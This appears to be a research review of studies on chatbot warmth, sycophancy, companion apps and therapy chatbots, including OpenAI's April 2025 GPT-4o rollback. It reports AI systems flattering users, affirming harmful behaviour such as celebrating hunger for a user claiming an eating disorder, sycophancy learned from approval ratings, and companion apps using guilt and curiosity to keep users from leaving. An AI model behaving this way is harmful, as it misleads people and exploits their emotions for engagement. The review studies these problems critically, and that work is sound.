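The warm models scored about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a set of school math problems, which suggests that training had not made them less capable in general. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so training does not seem to have weakened their safeguards. Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), which left less room for a correct answer, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

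In the most informative check, the researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional) and fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't by itself make a large model less accurate. The check doesn't establish whether warmth itself made the warm models less accurate, because the cold replies were also more direct, and a model that learns to answer directly may state the right answer more often.

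Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. The losses were smaller and less consistent. In the preprint, Qwen 32B lost 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B gained 4 points on plain questions and lost a similar amount only when the user was both mistaken and sad or angry. Writing "be warm" in a model's instructions can therefore cause the same problem as fine-tuning, but a company can't easily predict the effect.

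Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that there is no control in which models are fine-tuned on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. They ran this control on three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. Training on the original replies harmed performance about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama 8B's score on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They attribute the decline to training on long, casual chats, which prepares models poorly for short factual questions whatever the tone.

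This objection is strong for small models but weaker for the larger ones in the Oxford study, because using the same conversations to train them to be cold did little or no harm. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as much data, which makes a model more likely to lose abilities it had before.

Their second experiment suggests that warmth is partly to blame after all. They built two versions of a set of 4,803 examples that was closer to the tests, one warm throughout and one whose tone depended on the subject. Most scores changed little. The clear exception was an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Llama 8B's score fell from 50% to 27% with constant warmth, but only to 42% with the varied tone. The other two models also became less honest with constant warmth and did better with the varied tone. A developer who wants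 a kind chatbot would probably do better to train it to be warm when the subject calls for it than to be warm all the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem a year before the *Nature* article, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that changed the model's default personality to make it "more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users found that it flattered them. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which the chatbot provided.

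The sycophancy came from reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which reward signals score the model's replies. OpenAI's signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

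Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The honest reply wins as long as thumbs ratings make up less than a third of the total, so a company that tests small changes separately may notice nothing until their combined effect passes that point.

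OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't identify the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the approval process. In an A/B test, the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Only the expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, had doubts. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and released the update, which it later wrote was "the wrong call".

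By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good. It also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

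### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how sycophancy affects users, which neither the Oxford tests nor OpenAI's accounts did. The researchers studied advice, where there is seldom a correct answer to check against. They focused on what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it has contradicted the statement but still flattered the person.

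The first part of the study compared 11 models with people. It used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder quotes an exchange in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

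Overall, the study reports that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. This figure seems to be an average gap in percentage points, not a relative increase, because a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. People endorsed the action in 39% of the ordinary requests for advice but in none of the Reddit disputes, because of how the researchers had chosen the posts.

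Three experiments with 2,405 American adults then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. One chatbot affirmed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other did not affirm it. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

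| Change with the sycophantic replies | Two imagined-dispute experiments | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 points | +1.03 points |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smaller in the live chat but still clear. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. These results concern ordinary adults after a single conversation, unlike the cases of delusion and suicide that first drew attention to sycophancy.

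The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism in the other group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who felt surer of themselves may have been right. The study measured intentions immediately after the conversation and didn't follow up to find out whether participants made up with their friends.

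The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, making half warm and human-like and half neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This helps to explain the danger in the Oxford study. Training a model to be warm is risky mainly because it changes what the model affirms, and a chatbot that endorses bad behavior in a neutral tone seems to do about as much harm as a warm one. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a human had written the reply. People trusted the reply more when they believed this, but it influenced them just as much when they believed AI had written it. Labeling replies as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

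### Why user approval rewards flattery

Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots that affected their judgment. They rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more in the imagined disputes and the live chat, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view.

A thumbs-up button records the user's opinion a few seconds after they read the reply, when the flattery feels good and any harm has yet to appear. If the advice leads to a friendship ending three weeks later because nobody apologized, the training data won't include that. Nor will it include the opinion of the friend, who might have rated the advice very differently. A system that learns from these clicks can become more sycophantic without anyone at the company wanting that, and the change will appear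 as an improvement in the metrics.

Ratings from paid reviewers have the same weakness. A 2023 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, summarized in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), found that replies often earned higher ratings when they matched the user's stated view. Optimizing a model for such ratings could make it less truthful.

After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people come to regret, but may not help when they never recognize it. People in the experiments also became more willing to return, so a company that measures loyalty would count the flattery as a success.

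Removing the rating buttons wouldn't fully prevent sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to be warm without using ratings, and the models still became more sycophantic. The researchers suspect that this comes partly from the human writing that models learn from, since people who want to be kind often soften the truth or tell white lies. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

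### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI's later models flatter less than GPT-4o did, at least on simple tests. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, on the benchmark-tracking website Wizwand, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, with less reassuring results. Another language model plays a user who keeps pressing for agreement over five messages. Eight recent models were scored separately on whether they gave in or flattered and on whether they acknowledged what the user was going through. In one example, the user believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good reply insists that the earth is round while being kind about the humiliation.

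With ordinary instructions, the models failed in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27%. Of all the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so single-question tests like those in the Oxford study would miss most of them. The researchers wrote the conversations to provoke sycophancy and preferred ones on which a DeepSeek model had failed, so the rates don't measure how often people encounter it in daily use.

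The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Gemini's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, but it became cold, ignoring or distorting what users had shared in 42% of the conversations that tested for this, up from under 6%. GPT-6 Astra showed a smaller shift in the same direction, with sycophancy falling from 27% to 3% and coldness rising from 1% to 16%. A third set of instructions asked for both firm judgment and proportionate warmth. In the four models that received it, sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, and coldness stayed at or below its original level.

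Pulipaka and colleagues wrote those instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so the improvement may be smaller in other settings. They also didn't train any model to be warmer, and the five models in the Oxford study all date from 2024, so it is still unknown whether the same warm training would reduce a 2026 model's accuracy as much. But the results support part of what an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in 2025, that warmth and sycophancy are separate behaviors. A company can reduce one without losing the other if it measures both. When it adjusts only one, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up signal and Pulipaka and colleagues did with their accuracy prompt, the other can change unintentionally.

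## A month with a chatbot that seeks friendship

Attachment takes time to form, and a manner that charms people at first may bore them within a month. None of the experiments on warmth and flattery described so far lasted beyond a single conversation. The largest test over a longer period comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked about 2,000 British adults to talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly it sought their friendship. The institute has run dozens of studies on AI influence in two years, with more than 80,000 participants in total (AI Security Institute, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, 2026).

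### How a steering vector works

Kirk and colleagues set the chatbot's personality by changing the model's internal activity while it wrote. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Like other language models, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which revises it. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add at one layer:

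new activity = old activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the steering strength. In an invented example, suppose the model's activity is only three numbers, (0.2, 1.0, −0.5), and the steering vector is (0.4, −0.1, 0.3). With λ = 1, the new activity is (0.6, 0.9, −0.2). With λ = 0.5, the activity moves half as far, to (0.4, 0.95, −0.35), and with λ = −1, it moves in the opposite direction, to (−0.2, 1.1, −0.8). With λ = 0, the model behaves as usual.

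To find a list of numbers that corresponds to friendliness, the team had language models write almost 16,000 training examples. Each contained two replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. The friend-like replies joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in getting closer to the user. The team then left the model itself unchanged and adjusted only the steering vector, a little at a time, to reduce this quantity:

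loss = −log σ(d × β × (F − C))

F measures how much the vector raises the probability of the friend-like reply (the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one), and C measures the same for the cold reply. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. For each example, d is randomly set to +1 or −1. When d is +1, the training adds the vector, and the loss falls as the friend-like reply becomes more likely relative to the cold one. When d is −1, the training subtracts the vector, and the loss falls as the cold reply becomes relatively more likely. This produces a single vector that makes the model friendlier when added and more distant when subtracted.

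This method gives steadier control than a system prompt. The researchers simulated users who tried to change the chatbot's manner halfway through, for example by telling it to act more like a tool. Models with a prompted personality shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. This stability matters in a month-long trial because participants could otherwise change the personality they were supposed to be testing.

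The steering made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but its friend-like chatbots probably also flattered people more. The trial's results therefore apply to a friendly and somewhat sycophantic chatbot, which is also what Ibrahim and colleagues got when they trained models to be warm.

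### The four-week trial

The researchers recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general products such as ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomized whether participants would discuss their personal lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes each weekday. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end of the study.

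Most of the main results compare the two friend-like versions (λ above 0) with the two tool-like ones (λ below 0). Participants gave ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Friend-like minus tool-like, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
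| Relied on the chatbot, or wanted to | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Saw the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People felt closer to the friendlier chatbot but did not find it more useful. The moderately friendly version (λ = 0.5) had the largest effects on engagement and attachment, while the friendliest one put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 was about as friendly as Llama with λ = 0.28. A company that makes such a model friendlier should expect a smaller change than the table shows, because it would be starting from a fairly friendly chatbot rather than a cold one.

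Over the month, the friend-like chatbots' advantage in engagement over the tool-like ones shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, a drop of 62%. About half of the drop came from people tiring of the friend-like chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or roughly 3 points in all. The rest came from people growing to like the tool-like ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. A company that chooses a chatbot's personality from ratings of single conversations, as many do, will therefore overestimate how much users will value friendliness a month later.

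Sadness at the end of each week's conversations, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, while feelings of connection and of being understood fell. These changes were faster with the friendlier versions.

The month of friendly conversation made no measurable difference to people's wellbeing. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between friend-like and tool-like versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects, good or bad, over four weeks. People felt 2.5 points better right after talking with a friend-like chatbot, but this benefit also faded.

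The topic of conversation also had a small effect. People who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (−0.06 standard deviations), although they relied on the chatbot more. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations failed to help more than they directly harmed, since this group did about as well as people who had only one conversation.

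Memory, by contrast, had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. Friend-like chatbots without memory still seemed more personalized to people than tool-like ones did. In this trial, the chatbot's personality affected attachment more than its knowledge of the user did.

The chatbot's personality also changed what people believed about AI. After a month, those with a friend-like chatbot rated AI assistants 11 points higher for seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher for actually being conscious. The steering encouraged the model to express feelings and claim experiences, so part of this change rests on the chatbot's false or unsupported statements. That looks more like manipulation than rational persuasion. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and donations to charity with the chatbot, but Kirk and colleagues have left those results for a separate paper.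 The published trial can't show whether a chatbot that people have befriended is better at changing their minds on other subjects.

### What a goodbye measures

Ratings of sadness depend on what people are willing to admit, so the researchers added a test of behavior. At the end of the study, they announced that they would shut down the servers and let participants either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In total, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about parting than the others (65.6 points compared with 35.9).

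Another 1,506 people faced the same choice after only one conversation with the chatbot. The odds of a goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one conversation. Since 44% said goodbye after a month, this implies a share of about 28% after one conversation. The share therefore rose by a little over half, although the paper describes people as "twice as likely" to say goodbye.

The 44% covers all five versions, including the cold ones. The friend-like and tool-like versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.39), partly because surprisingly many people said goodbye to the coldest chatbot. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The rise from 28% to 44% is therefore poor evidence about the effect of friendliness. It may reflect daily contact, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation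 or a month of them, and some of the goodbyes may have been mere politeness.

### Whether the pattern amounts to dependence

Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure people get from something, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can go on wanting what they no longer enjoy. In the trial, participants' enjoyment of the friend-like chatbots declined, but they felt sadder at parting and more interested in future AI companionship than with the tool-like ones. Gausen (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes the pattern as addiction-like in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*.

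For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose over the month while enjoyment fell, which the paper calls a signal of "dependency formation". There was one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a friend-like version instead of a tool-like one. The figure was one for every 11 when friendly chats about personal matters were compared with tool-like chats about policy.

The main classification uses only the direction of each person's two trends, so these figures are not rates of addiction. Someone whose enjoyment fell from 70 to 68 while their sadness rose from 10 to 14 would count. Average enjoyment fell only for the friend-like versions, so more of their users were bound to fit the profile.

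The sadness may also have a more ordinary explanation, since it rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. People may feel the same at the end of an evening class that no longer excites them much. Kirk and colleagues respond that in a healthy friendship, understanding deepens as novelty fades, whereas participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. That is a reasonable objection to calling the chatbot a good friend, but it doesn't show that anyone was dependent on it.

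Clinicians would look for other signs. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies and treated use as a problem when someone loses control over it, lets it crowd out other parts of life or continues despite real harm. The four-week trial could hardly have detected any of these signs, because the researchers paid people to show up each weekday and kept the conversations short. The trial's paper says that severe dependence is a poor description of its results and instead suggests displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces something better.

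Researchers also disagree about whether these bonds are attachments in the psychological sense. In attachment theory, an attachment has four features: staying close to someone, turning to them in distress, drawing enough security from them to explore the world, and suffering when separated. According to an article from Harvard, Julian De Freitas, a researcher at its business school, argues that users of companion apps show all four, based partly on a study of 14 users of the app Replika. Impram and Szabo's team concludes that the studies it reviewed do not establish this. Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation directly and came close to measuring whether people turned to the chatbot for help, but they did not ask whether it made anyone more secure in the rest of life.

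Some users clearly do form strong bonds with chatbots. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some people grieved when a companion app updated its chatbot's personality, much as some ChatGPT users did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A trial of the general public may include few such people, and its average results can hide their reactions.

### ChatGPT by text and by voice

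A similar trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, with a final sample of 981 participants, had different findings on friendliness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and content. They also assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

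The clearest randomized result was that people spent more time with the voice chatbots, averaging 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, compared with 4.35 for text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group. The differences were tiny, with coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging voice on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness (0.03) but less dependence than open conversation.

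Adjusting for time spent makes even these results less reliable, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. Among people who spent six minutes a day, those using the text version were unusually keen, while those using the engaging voice were typical. Keen users may be more prone to dependence anyway, which could make voice look better than it is.

A more engaging voice did not make people more dependent in this trial, which seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' findings. This may be partly because the text chatbot was also warm. An automated classifier labeled 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Text users also became the most dependent. But users of the neutral voice became no less dependent than users of the engaging voice, so the trial doesn't support a simple rule that warmth creates dependence.

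The finding that heavy users were lonelier is a correlation. Participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. Long chats may have caused these problems, but it is just as possible that people whose month was going badly talked to ChatGPT more.

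Across all groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Companion apps that won't take goodbye for an answer

A friendly chatbot can also put pressure on users directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when someone tries to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which signals exactly when the app is about to lose their attention. In three sets of past conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest ones.

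The researchers tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then announced that it was leaving. The team did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

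The paper's headline rate of 37.4% is the average of the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31.2%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that the user was hurting the chatbot by leaving. Others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

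De Freitas and colleagues think that companies have a motive to design such replies, because most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra features. The audit found no such replies from Flourish, which shows that a companion app can do without them. But the audit can't establish intent. Several of the apps offer fictional characters, many of them created by users, and a language model playing a clingy character may produce a clingy farewell even if the company didn't instruct it to.

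To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 |
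| "One more thing" to say (fear of missing out) | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 41.7 | 0.93 |

All five messages kept people longer than the polite goodbye. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" applies only to the number of messages. Time increased about sixfold at most, to just over a minute and a half. Participants were also told when to say goodbye, so someone who needs to leave might be harder to keep.

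Curiosity kept people in the chat when Jessie had "one more thing" to say. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger led people to write more in reply to all five messages, but it didn't keep them in the chat for longer. Guilt had no detectable effect, which the researchers expected after such a short acquaintance. In the 250 continued conversations they read, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% were polite about it. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". The messages were manipulative in the ordinary sense because they exploited curiosity and good manners to override a choice the person had already made.

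These tactics may also harm the company. In a final experiment, people who saw manipulative farewells felt more manipulated, were more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, and thought the company was more open to legal action. Needy and coercive messages provoked these reactions most strongly. But these were stated intentions, and resentment may not restrain companies much, because they could choose subtler messages that keep users without annoying them. The "one more thing" message kept people longest, yet only 4% of the continued chats that followed it contained a negative reaction, compared with 33% after Jessie grabbed the user's arm.

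### Loneliness over weeks and years

The most favorable evidence on companion chatbots comes from short studies. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, summarizes experiments in which a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Moen writes for a company that makes its own app, but the summary also includes less favorable results over longer periods. Dolan mentions a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. A lonely person may well welcome such support on a bad evening, whether or not it reduces their loneliness in the long term.

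In longer randomized trials, the benefit mostly disappears. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The comparison is a useful check on claims that companion chatbots are addictive, because few people consider word games dangerous.

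In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, two weeks without AI assistants made ChatGPT users slightly less lonely, which suggests that chatbot use had displaced contact with other people. Participants who saw more of others and enjoyed it more in the first week tended to be less lonely by the end. The break did not improve people's emotional state or wider wellbeing. It helped heavy daily users no more than light ones, which counts against the idea that long chats explain the loneliness of heavy users in Fang and colleagues' trial. People who had held their accounts longest benefited most.

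Studies that follow people for a year are less favorable to chatbots, but none of them assigned anyone to use one. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted more use, so a lonely person could get caught in a cycle. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI about a year apart and concludes that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing, partly because people have less contact with other people. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers used a statistical correction for the missing 63%, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people dropped out, and may not account for those who lost interest in the app or became too unhappy to answer.

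A study by Yutong Zhang and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* found the lowest wellbeing among users who confided most in AI companions, especially if they had few people to talk to. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a commentary on the study, concludes that confiding in a chatbot lowers wellbeing, which this kind of evidence cannot establish. People confide more when they have more troubles, and those without friends have fewer alternatives, so the same pattern could appear even if the chatbot helped a little.

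The trials and the surveys may also have produced different results because their participants differed, as did how much they used chatbots. In the trials by Kirk and Fang, a broad range of adults talked with a chatbot for a few minutes a day for a month. The Character.AI survey followed people who had chosen a companion app, most of whom were still using chatbots a year later. An average effect close to zero in the first group doesn't rule out harm to some people in the second and comfort to others.

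## Therapy chatbots: a clinical trial and reported harms

The month-long trials of friendly chatbots found almost no average change in people's mental health, but those chatbots were not designed to treat anything. A therapy chatbot guides people with a recognized problem, such as depression, through exercises that psychologists already use. Its makers also want users to trust it and come back, so it depends on some of the same emotional influence that makes companion apps worrying.

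### The Therabot trial

In March 2025, *NEJM AI* published the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth College laboratory had been developing since 2019. The team trained a language model on expert-curated dialogues between therapists and patients that followed cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior. When Therabot detected signs of suicidal thinking, it showed the user a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

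The researchers advertised on Meta's platforms and recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Those who tried it spent about six hours on it in total and sent an average of 260 messages.

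Depression fell in both groups, but it fell further with Therabot. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average changes on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27:

| Time since the start | Fall with Therabot | Fall on the waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 points | 2.63 points | 3.50 points |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |

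Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot. At four weeks, both differences were about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large effect.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the better-known figures, average falls of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare Therabot's users with their own starting scores, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. Over eight weeks, people on the waiting list improved by more than half as much on the depression scale without using the chatbot. People tend to answer an advertisement for treatment when they feel especially bad, and many then feel somewhat better whatever they do. The difference between the two groups, 3.5 to 3.7 points on the depression scale, is the fairer measure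 of what Therabot added.

Users also reported a bond with Therabot about as strong as outpatients report with human therapists. They often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, told Dartmouth that the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

Staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them and contacted participants when something went wrong. According to Heinz and colleagues, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Corrections were rare relative to the roughly 26,000 messages that users sent, but there was about one for every eight users. At the same rate, an unsupervised product with a million users would leave about 120,000 inappropriate replies uncorrected.

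Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* that the trial's researchers had also screened out anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. That is normal caution in a first trial, but there is no guarantee that users of a chatbot on the open market have been screened in this way. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully on its own in mental health care.

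### What a waiting list can't show

Therabot's users got exercises, daily messages, a sense that someone was paying attention and a new reason to hope, while people on the waiting list got none of these. The trial is good evidence that the whole package helped, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the CBT, the attention or the expectation of getting better.

Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Those who had spent six hours with a promising new app may have rated their improvement generously, while those still waiting for it may have given worse ratings out of disappointment. Jacobson compared the results with those of gold-standard therapy from a human, but no group in the trial saw a therapist, so the comparison depends on other studies with other patients.

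In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to use an app called ChatMind, use ordinary ChatGPT or receive no treatment for three weeks. ChatMind's developers designed it to deliver a short, goal-centered form of therapy, while the ChatGPT group just talked about whatever was bothering them. Compared with no treatment, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression scale, fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and by 0.44 with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure, and neither had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale.

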